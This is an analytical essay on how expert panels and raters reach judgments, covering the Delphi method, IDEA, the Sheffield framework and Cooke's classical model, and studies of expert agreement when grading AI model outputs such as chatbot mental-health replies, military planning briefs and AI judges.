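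This last step doesn't prove that broader discussion caused the split votes. A product with mixed results would probably lead to both a wide-ranging discussion and a divided committee. All the committees also changed their voting system at the same time, so there was no control group, and anything else that changed at the FDA around 2007 could have contributed.

The paper also has some evidence on accuracy, which is rare in research on panels. It counted a recommendation to approve a drug as a mistake if the drug later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons or the FDA added its most serious type of warning. Such mistakes were less common after the change, even though the committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs. This is encouraging, but problems with the older drugs had more years to come to light, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. The measure also misses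 good drugs that a committee wrongly opposed.

Some evidence does not fit simple herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined split votes on one FDA device panel between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke or voted later were more likely to be in the minority. If they had mainly copied earlier voters, they should have joined the majority more often. However, the study left out unanimous votes, so it would have missed any meetings where everyone copied the first voter.

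The link between speaking late and being in the minority also appeared at meetings where members voted simultaneously. Seating determined speaking order, so the early speakers may have set the direction of the discussion and a majority formed around them. This would conflict with the ICML result, but the committee members spoke aloud and had not first seen a full set of written reviews from their colleagues. Simultaneous voting hides the votes, but members still speak in sequence, so an organiser worried about this could randomise the speaking order for each question.

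## The Delphi method and its tests against known answers

Even when the speaking order is randomised, somebody speaks first. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping panel members apart. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, reads an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then answers again. The process usually takes two to four rounds.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In an early application, described in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), they asked experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Nobody could check these estimates. The method has since spread to many fields, most notably medicine, where RAND describes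 it as a gold-standard way to collect expert opinion. Researchers have mainly tested whether it makes estimates more accurate by using questions whose answers they could look up.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, blames the poor results of ordinary meetings on dominant members, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, but how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. The Delphi method's features address these problems, and *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) adds that anonymity and repeated rounds make it easier for people to change their minds.

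| Feature | What the organiser does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Collects answers by questionnaire and hides who gave them | Dominant members sway the group |
| Repeated rounds | Asks the same question again after each summary | People stick to an answer they have defended in public |
| Controlled feedback | Sends only a summary of the previous round | Talk drifts towards personal or group interests |
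| Statistical summary | Uses the median or mean of the last answers as the result | Members feel they must all agree |

### Two rounds with five experts

Suppose that five experts estimate what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a new AI model will solve. The numbers are invented.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Expert 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Expert 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Expert 4 | 50 | 45 |
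| Expert 5 | 80 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 40 |
| Middle three answers | 20–50 | 35–45 |

After round 1, the organiser tells everyone that the median is 30 and that the middle three answers run from 20 to 50. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the next step, in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them. Here, those people are Experts 1 and 5. Expert 1 writes that the previous model failed on all the longer tasks. Expert 5 writes that the new model can try again after a failure, which the previous one could not. The organiser circulates both comments without names.

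Expert 2 had not thought about repeated attempts, and moves from 20 to 40. Only changes like this can move the median. As Dalkey points out, if everyone had moved closer to 30 without crossing it, the answers would have converged but the median would still have been 30.

Suppose the model then solves 48% of the tasks. The median's error has fallen from 18 points to 8, but 48 now falls outside the range of the middle three answers, which included it after round 1. The panel's members now agree more closely than their accuracy justifies.

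### Almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues tested the method on university students, mostly from UCLA. The researchers asked questions that the students couldn't answer from memory but could make an informed guess about, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, the students saw the group's median and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers).

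From the first round to the second, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. In all 11 groups, the median got better at least as often as it got worse. The improvements were mostly small, partly because many first-round medians were already close to the truth. When a group started out very accurate, a second round tended to make its answer worse.

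Reconsidering answers without feedback did not improve them. Two groups answered 20 questions each a second time, and their medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. Dalkey writes that the same groups showed definite improvement once they received feedback in a third round, but the published figures support this for only one of them. That group improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the other improved on six and got worse on six.

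The experiments also suggest why feedback can work. Students whose answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and those who kept their answers tended to have been more accurate to begin with. Suppose the true value is 45, three students keep answers that average 40, and two others start with answers that average 80. The group's mean is 56, an error of 11. If the two both change their answers to 56, the mean falls to 46.4, an error of 1.4.

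But if the true value is 80, the same movement increases the error from 24 to 33.6. Convergence helps only when the people who keep their answers know more than the people who change them. This was usually true of the students, but it may not be true of a panel that judges AI models. In the trial by Teplitskiy and colleagues, high-status reviewers changed their scores less often, but their reviews seemed no better than other reviewers'.

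Convergence was only part of the explanation. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. Dalkey concludes that students used some knowledge in the second round that they had not used in the first, though the truth influenced their changes much less than the median did.

### Comparisons with meetings and simple averages

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered half of 20 questions by questionnaire and the other half by discussion. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion result on seven. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, 23 people first revised their answers after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and the new median was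 better on eight questions and worse on four. After they talked in groups of two or three and answered again, the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight.

Dalkey cites a more one-sided result from a study by Robert Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 and less accurate on two. When the Delphi groups later discussed some of the indices face to face, their forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, while those of groups that had not used Delphi improved in six of nine. Discussion may help people who have not yet exchanged much information and harm those who already have a good joint estimate, but these numbers are too small to confirm this.

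The most favourable review of such studies, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), counts how often Delphi groups did better or worse than the alternatives.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of independent estimates | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary meeting | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

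Leaving out ties, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time if Delphi had no advantage over averaging. A split as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time if Delphi had no advantage over ordinary meetings, so the evidence that it beats them is much weaker than the ratio suggests. Both calculations assume that researchers published their results regardless of outcome, and the counts weight small and large improvements equally. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and they warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways, including the panel's expertise and the kind of feedback.

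Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review was less favourable, finding no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. According to Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* ("On the evaluation of the Delphi technique"), Woudenberg covered 14 studies and concluded that accuracy depends largely on other things, such as the group leader's skill, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. Häder thinks these attempts at a general verdict failed because organisers run Delphi in so many different ways.

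Delphi probably improves somewhat on a simple average, but an average takes far less time. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A team that grades thousands of AI outputs would usually gain more by adding independent raters. Delphi makes more sense for a few difficult risk estimates, where experts may know different things.

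Few of these studies tested whether two separate Delphi panels would agree. Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique published by RAND itself. Woudenberg postponed a definite conclusion but thought the method was unlikely to be reliable. Dalkey found that the medians of two groups became more alike as the groups grew, but he formed these groups by drawing at random from a pool of students' answers. His result shows that averaging makes estimates more repeatable, which the Spearman-Brown formula already predicts. It provides little evidence about panels whose members have influenced one another through feedback.

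### Convergence by conformity

Anonymity stops experts in a Delphi study from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still defer to the group's median. An expert who moves towards the median may have learned something or may just dislike being the odd one out. Woudenberg concluded that consensus in Delphi studies comes mainly from pressure to conform, and that the statistical summary sent to participants creates this pressure.

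Dalkey's data are consistent with this. In the first round, groups with a wider spread of answers tended to have larger errors, so the spread gave some warning of a bad estimate. After feedback, the answers moved closer together, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. At any given spread, the average error was larger in the second round than in the first. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, a review of methods for writing medical guidelines, also concludes that repeated rounds produce some convergence but that it is unclear whether they increase accuracy.

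Häder tested the Delphi method twice at German research institutions. Over three rounds, panels of 20 and 32 experts estimated the results of population surveys, such as how many people had chosen each answer. The error shrank on 63% of the 58 tasks, but on 12 tasks the true value was outside the range of all the experts' final answers. The contrast was sharpest on ten tasks that used questions with a four-step answer scale, where the error fell on nine but the final range missed the true value on five. On these tasks, the range of the experts' answers was therefore not a reliable margin of error.

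Many Delphi organisers nevertheless treat agreement as the goal and declare consensus when 70–80% of the panel agrees. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, call such thresholds arbitrary and warn that they can hide dissent and differences in reasoning. Suppose four of five experts consider a model safe to release. Two of the four think it lacks dangerous skills, and the other two think it has these skills but trust a filter to block their use. If a later test defeats the filter, support for release falls from 80% to 40%. An organiser who publishes the first-round answers and the reasons alongside the final result would let readers see that half of this support depends on the filter.

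A change of opinion is also a poor measure of success. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, varied how many other people's opinions forecasters saw. This number affected how likely forecasters were to change their forecasts, but not how much the forecasts improved.

### Feeding back reasons

An expert who sees only the median learns that others disagree, but not why. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, argue that such feedback cancels the method's main advantage. Delphi avoids some of the harm that meetings do, but members who see only numbers lose the chance to learn from one another.

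Early tests gave little evidence that sharing reasons makes a group's estimates more accurate. Dalkey asked students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers to explain them, and showed the group a summary of the explanations. A control group saw only numbers. The reasons did not improve the group's accuracy. In another experiment with reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse, but there was no control group to show whether the reasons were responsible. However, the students had little relevant knowledge to share, and Dalkey notes that none of the experiments included hard information in the feedback.

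Rowe and Wright found a clearer difference in an experiment published in 1996. Forecasters who saw other people's reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who saw a median or received no feedback, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. The other forecasters made larger changes, which did not generally improve accuracy. This fits the trial by Liu and colleagues, in which reviewers revised their scores appropriately after seeing a corrected graph.

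Reasons therefore seem most useful when they contain facts that other members don't have, such as Expert 5's point about repeated attempts. A panel judging an AI model could circulate test results and arguments after the first round and hold back the median until everyone has answered again. This would reduce the median's influence, but nobody seems to have tested it on such a panel.

### IDEA

Some later protocols bring back discussion but keep the private estimates. One is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it to estimate risks from AI and describe it as a modified Delphi process. It has four steps:

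1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers. The experts compare their evidence and clear up differences in how they understood the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private.
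4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers mathematically, usually by taking their mean.

The discussion is for sharing evidence and removing misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. For example, if one expert counts a cyberattack as successful once the attacker has broken in, while another counts it only if it causes damage, they are estimating different things and the average of their estimates means little.

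Before combining the ranges, the organiser converts them to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 30 and is 60% confident in a range of 20 to 40. To get a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 15 to 45. This rule is convenient, but the expert might not have chosen those limits.

In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 participants in eight groups to predict 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgments were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved both. All the groups followed the same protocol, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from discussion.

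Dalkey had already tried asking for more than a single number. In two experiments, students gave three values for each question, which they judged to have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being above the true answer. The students had no difficulty with this. Between rounds, the group's estimate improved on 24 of 40 questions and got worse on six. This was better than in most of the other experiments, but only one of the two had a control group, and that group also received a different kind of feedback.

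### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield elicitation framework, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, does ask the group for a joint answer. The answer is a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The experts read a summary of the evidence and practise on an unrelated question.
2. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the quantity, and the facilitator fits a curve to them.
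3. The facilitator shows all the curves, and the experts discuss why they differ.
4. The group agrees on a curve that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.
5. The facilitator explains what the curve implies, such as a 10% chance of more than 60 successful attacks, and the group adjusts it until its members accept the implications.

The imaginary observer makes agreement easier because the experts can keep their own opinions and only have to agree on how much weight an outsider should give each argument. This lets the group favour a well-supported estimate over a poor one, which an equal-weight average can't do. But face-to-face negotiation also brings back the influence of dominant members and the pressure to agree, both of which Delphi was supposed to remove, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

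### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Experts answer these along with the real questions. The test questions come from the same field, and the organiser knows the answers or will soon know them. For each question, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert's 5th percentile is the value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

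The model first scores calibration. An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, and over many questions the true answers should fall into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as the actual expert did. The table gives approximate scores for three invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

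| True answers in each band | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |

An expert could achieve good calibration with extremely wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over a wide range of values. The weight is:

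weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get a weight of zero. The organiser then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight more than information does, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of 100 or more, while information scores vary much less. Suppose that the second expert in the table has an information score of 1 and the third, who gives narrower ranges, has a score of 2. Their weights before rescaling are 0.62 and 0.012, so the second expert gets 98% of the total, because the third had four more misses on 20 questions. Many studies use only about ten test questions, which makes luck even more important.

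The organiser can't fairly judge these weights on the same questions that produced them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke therefore analysed 33 professional studies using cross-validation, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and evaluating them on the other 20%. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used for both steps. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 0.1% chance that performance weights would do better in 26 or more studies.

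This result depends on the scoring rule. Colson and Cooke multiplied calibration by information, the same product that sets the weights. On the questions they had held back, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. They scored higher overall because they were narrower, although they were somewhat less reliable about where the truth would fall. A planner choosing between ordinary budgets might accept this trade, but a developer worried about a rare catastrophe might prefer the wider distribution.

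Robert Clemen had raised a more basic doubt in 2008. He held back one test question at a time in 14 studies and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this procedure is unfair to these weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong increases that expert's weight, and the weights are then tested on that same question. The later analysis reduces this problem by holding back several questions at once, but this leaves fewer questions for setting the weights.

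Weighting experts by their performance is worth trying when an organiser has at least a few dozen relevant test questions and the experts differ a lot in skill. With fewer questions, equal weights are a safer default. An organiser can also calculate the result with both sets of weights and, if the decision changes, examine the judgments of the experts responsible for the change.

### Questions that never receive an answer

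All these tests compare estimates with a known answer, and many risk estimates will never have one. Lorenz and Fritz give as an example the probability that an attacker with certain skills succeeds against a defended target. Suppose that one panel says 10% and another says 30%. A single successful attack is compatible with both. Twenty similar attacks would help, since the first panel would expect about two successes and the second about six, but defenders would probably change their systems long before the twentieth. Murray and colleagues say that there is too little data on actual harm from AI to check their risk models properly.

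Lorenz and Fritz, who use language models in place of human experts, propose indirect tests that would also work for human panels. Estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they should move in the right direction when the evidence changes. For example, an organiser could give half of a panel a report that describes a serious safeguard failure and the other half the same report without it. If both halves give the same estimate of risk, something is wrong. But estimates that pass this test could still all be ten times too high.

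Success on test questions may not carry over to forecasts of misuse either. The students' almanac questions had fixed, known answers, whereas the amount of misuse depends on what attackers, defenders and governments do next. A cybersecurity expert may be good at predicting an AI model's score on a set of hacking tasks and poor at predicting how many criminals will use that model. Cooke's model would give this expert a high weight on both kinds of question if all the test questions were about scores.

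A release decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgment. Dalkey suggests three signs that a group's value judgments have some substance: individual answers are not scattered arbitrarily, they converge after feedback, and similar groups reach similar results. The third sign would be the most useful, because conformity alone could produce convergence within a group. Dalkey also mentions some evidence that people converge very little when expressing personal values. Members of a release panel might therefore agree on a 2% chance of serious harm and still disagree about whether 2% is too high. The organiser should ask for the probability and the acceptable limit separately, because a single vote on release would not show which one the panel disagrees about.

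## Ratings of model outputs: how far experts agree

Value judgments also affect much smaller decisions than whether to release a model. A psychiatrist who grades a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user has to weigh a warm answer that keeps the user talking against a cautious one that refers the user to a crisis line. Two competent psychiatrists may weigh these differently even with the same grading form. They may also disagree because, for example, the form is unclear or one of them missed a sentence. An organiser needs to know the cause, because a clearer form would help with confusion over wording but would not settle a difference in values.

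### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 replies that four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) gave to mental-health prompts. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and varied how severe the user's symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising on examples. Each then scored every reply alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

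The table gives the single-rater ICC and Krippendorff's alpha for each factor, followed by each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
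| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.27 | 0.15 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The pooled ICC for one rater was 0.27, and averaging all three raters' scores raised it only to 0.53. Even 0.27 slightly overstates their agreement. The ICCs for the eight separate factors averaged 0.21, and the pooled figure is probably higher because it also counts differences between factors, such as the raters' lower scores for boundaries than for harm.

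The replies may explain part of the low agreement. On the harm scales, where 5 means the rater sees no harm, the psychiatrists' averages ranged from 3.94 to 4.78. If most replies were fairly harmless, the raters had few real differences to detect, which lowers an ICC, as it did in the studies of successful grant applications. A set with more dangerous replies would have better tested whether psychiatrists can recognise one.

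Raters disagreed more about replies on some of the most dangerous subjects. Scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm divided the raters most, but their results show a slightly higher figure for hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD was significant (p = 0.02) but only 0.14 points. ADHD was also the least disputed of ten categories, and choosing an extreme category for a comparison makes a significant result more likely.

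The amount of disagreement also varied by model. The raters disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5's replies and most about empathy when rating Grok-4's. Organisers should therefore measure agreement again for each new model.

### Different principles or an unclear scale

In interviews after the grading, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and graded harmless replies fairly generously. Rater B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a user who finds a reply cold may close the chat and not try again. Rater C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and to say plainly that the model was an AI and not a professional.

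Jafari and colleagues argue that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that averaging scores across them produces a standard that none of the experts holds. Their best example is the boundaries scores, where Rater A gave 170 replies a 4 and Rater C gave 163 of those replies a 2. The average is 3, which on this scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought that. An organiser who averages the scores has chosen a standard for chatbots without stating or defending it.

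This point about averaging holds whatever caused the disagreement. With only three raters, it is harder to show that clinical principles caused it. Each philosophy had only one representative, so readers cannot tell whether a score reflects a principle or a personal habit. The psychiatrists explained their scores afterwards and may have found reasons for instinctive choices. Each rated every reply only once, so some of the disagreement could be occasion noise. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it.

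The negative alpha for boundaries (−0.20) may largely reflect differences in how strictly the raters scored. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But if one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any reply above another. Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that differences in strictness made up about two-thirds of the variance on this factor, and that without them the ICC would be between 0.2 and 0.3, much like the ICCs for the other factors. Because all three psychiatrists scored every reply, an organiser who only wants to rank the models could easily correct for these differences. They remain a problem for anyone who has to decide whether a reply's disclaimer is good enough.

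The scale may have caused much of the gap. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a referral to professional care when the user needs it. A reply that refers the user to a professional but doesn't state that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater C seems to have chosen a 2 because the disclaimer was missing, and Rater A a 4 because the reply included a referral.

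Jafari and colleagues also describe Rater C's scores as coherent because, they say, C found the replies both less adequate and more harmful than A and B did. But they have the harm scales backwards. Under the study's own definitions, C's high scores on these scales mean that C considered the replies less harmful.

To tell whether psychiatrists' ratings differ because of principles or habits, a researcher would need several psychiatrists with each approach, and would have them describe it before they see any replies. If those who share an approach agree much more with one another than with the rest, the approach matters. Broad labels would probably not be enough to identify a shared approach. Raters A and B both described their orientation as "biopsychosocial" (considering biological, psychological and social causes together), yet A scored higher than B in 46% of comparisons and lower in only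 16%.

### Questions that raters can answer from the text

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on one of its questions. The researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a simulated user whose odd experiences gradually turned into delusions. Four trained psychology students rated all 449 replies. Alpha was 0.76 for how far the model had come in recognising the problem, on a scale from taking the user's ideas at face value (1) to treating them steadily as a clinical matter (4). It was only 0.35 for emotional support, which the students rated as absent, rare or frequent.

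The students' agreement cannot fairly be compared with the psychiatrists', because the students had learned one set of definitions and had no clinical philosophies of their own to defend. The replies they rated also varied far more, since three models adopted a clinical view within six days and four never did. Comparing the students' agreement on the two questions is more informative, because the same students rated the same replies on both. A rater can point to the sentence where a model first suggests that the user may be unwell, but has to judge the amount of emotional support more by impression. Recognition may also have varied more than support, which would raise its alpha.

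Sterna and colleagues say they did not analyse the emotional-support ratings further, but they do use them, with a warning, to compare models. Among replies that consistently treated the user's state as clinical, two versions of GPT-5.1 averaged about 2.5 and 2.7 out of 3 for support, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged about 1.1. A gap that large may well be real, but the ratings are too unreliable to rank models with closer scores.

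The study also shows that a clearer definition can improve agreement. The students flagged replies in which the model advised the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Agreement was low (alpha 0.17) because some students counted any recommendation of treatment, while others required explicit advice to step away from the chatbot. The researchers split the question in two, and two coders then independently judged a sample of the replies. They agreed on 95% of cases about advice to step away (kappa 0.90) and on 84% about recommendations of professional help (kappa 0.68). The second test used fewer people and a smaller sample, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

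The same remedy might have worked for the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. Raters could have answered one question about whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and another about whether it recommends professional care. Raters A and C would probably have agreed on what each reply contained, and could then have disagreed openly about what it should contain.

The pattern was similar when Caban and three AI models each coded the 55 papers on AI agents. They agreed closely on which agreement statistic a paper reported, if any (alpha 0.83), which can be read directly from the paper. They agreed much less on whether that statistic suited the study's design (0.54), which takes judgment.

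### Pass-or-fail requirements

Some benchmarks divide a grade into dozens of pass-or-fail requirements. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for military planning. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief, which a grader checks against 74 to 170 requirements. One requirement is that the brief recognises the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for possible regime change.

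Four qualified planners judged the same ten briefs, each making nineteen pass-or-fail decisions per brief, or 190 in total. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.42, and the planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 decisions. Pass-or-fail requirements can still call for judgment. For example, a brief might mention both civilian protection and regime change without quite saying that the two conflict.

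Some requirements describe mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. On these, a "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake. The planners' notes suggest that this confusing wording lowered agreement, and the researchers later found thirteen requirements worded the wrong way round and corrected them. An organiser can avoid the problem by making "pass" mean the same thing for every requirement.

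Experts can disagree even about whether an answer contains a particular fact. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) evaluated their own company's search service for scientific literature. Three biomedical experts marked whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each required claim. Their agreement on whether an answer stated a claim, measured by alpha, was 0.53. It ranged from 0.75 for sepsis questions to 0.20 for immunology questions, although the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims.

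Graders may therefore still disagree when a grade is split into small requirements, but the organiser can see which requirements they disagree on. Two or three graders can then try out the wording on a small sample and rewrite whatever they read differently.

### Ways to settle disagreements

When graders disagree, an organiser can ask a third person to decide, have the graders discuss the case, drop the case, or keep all the ratings. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, asked a third person to decide, dropped some cases, and recorded why the experts had disagreed. The experts in this study wrote an answer key rather than rating a model's outputs, but the same problems arise in both kinds of work.

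The researchers prepared 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Two of four oncologists independently answered each question from the patient's records. The two agreed on 326 questions (65%). A senior haematologist compared the two answers on most of the others, checked the records and settled 143 (29%). The researchers excluded the remaining 31 (6%), nearly all because both oncologists had declined to answer.

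Most of the disagreements that the haematologist settled were minor. In 39%, the two answers meant the same thing, and in 36%, one oncologist had made a slip that would not affect treatment. Only 8% (12 questions) involved clinical conclusions that would have led to different care. If we count equivalent answers and answers that differed only in detail as agreement, the oncologists agreed on about 77% of the questions instead of 65%. A list of accepted synonyms would have saved the haematologist much of this work.

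Adjudication works well for questions like these because the records usually contain an answer that a careful third reader can find. It also gives one person a lot of power. The same haematologist drafted the questions, decided the disputed answers and later reviewed the 115 cases in which an AI system's answer differed from the final key. In 11 of these the system was right and the key was wrong, and in another 39 both answers were defensible. The key may contain more errors, because nobody reviewed the questions on which it agreed with the system. Having a second person adjudicate a random sample of cases would show how far the key depends on one person's judgment.

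When experts disagree about values, an adjudicator can't look up the answer. Jafari and colleagues argue that having an adjudicator settle the boundaries scores would have required one psychiatrist to give up a clinical philosophy. They also worry that longer discussion might produce agreement by conformity. The grant-review experiments support this concern, since members of each panel came to agree with one another but not any more with other panels. A short discussion is still useful when one grader has missed a sentence or misread the question, as long as the organiser keeps the earlier scores.

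Excluding disputed cases takes the least work but can be the most misleading method. A question that nobody can answer from the records is a poor test of medical knowledge, but it can show whether a model admits that the information is missing or invents it. A benchmark that excludes every output on which psychiatrists disagree would lose many of the replies about suicide. Organisers should at least report how many cases they excluded and of what type.

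Keeping the full distribution of ratings works best when experts disagree about values. For a disputed reply, the organiser would report that one psychiatrist gave it a 4 and another a 2, with their reasons, as well as the average of 3. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach beforehand and labelling their ratings with it. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach fits its work. The researchers also recommend treating strong disagreement as a warning, so that similar conversations get a more cautious response or a human reviewer. Someone still has to choose a rule for combining the ratings when a developer needs one number, such as a score to train a model on or a threshold for release. Keeping the individual ratings makes that choice visible and lets others see what a different rule would have produced.

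### An AI judge as another rater

Human experts can grade only a small part of what developers need graded. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected 190 decisions from each of their four planners, while the AI model GPT-5.6 graded more than a thousand briefs against the full list of requirements. To check the model's grading, they added it to the panel as a fifth planner. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) fell only from 0.42 to 0.41, and they conclude that the model grades like a qualified planner.

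This conclusion is accurate but modest, because the planners did not agree very well, and a new rater can fairly easily join a divided panel without lowering its agreement. When four planners split two against two, a fifth rater agrees with exactly two of them whichever way it votes, so a careful judgment and a coin toss have the same effect on agreement. The 26 split decisions therefore provide no evidence about the judge.

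Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left out these splits when they compared the judge with the majority of planners. The judge matched the majority on 78% of the other 164 decisions. Counting each split as half a match would lower this to 74%. The researchers also chose the judge's instructions partly by how well those instructions performed on this same sample, so agreement would probably be slightly lower on new briefs. A fairer test compares each planner with the majority of the other three. The planners' average kappa in this test was 0.52, and the judge's was 0.46.

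An AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with one another and still be too unreliable to use. In Dorm and Vesterbacka's study, the main judge's average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. Careless mistakes by either expert lower their agreement with each other, so a judge that makes fewer of them can match both experts better than they match each other. A judge that shares the experts' common blind spots can also do this. Before collecting any labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call a judge adequate only if the experts reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim. The experts reached 0.53, so the researchers gave no verdict on the judge, although the study was a company's evaluation of its own product and a favourable verdict would have been easy to present.

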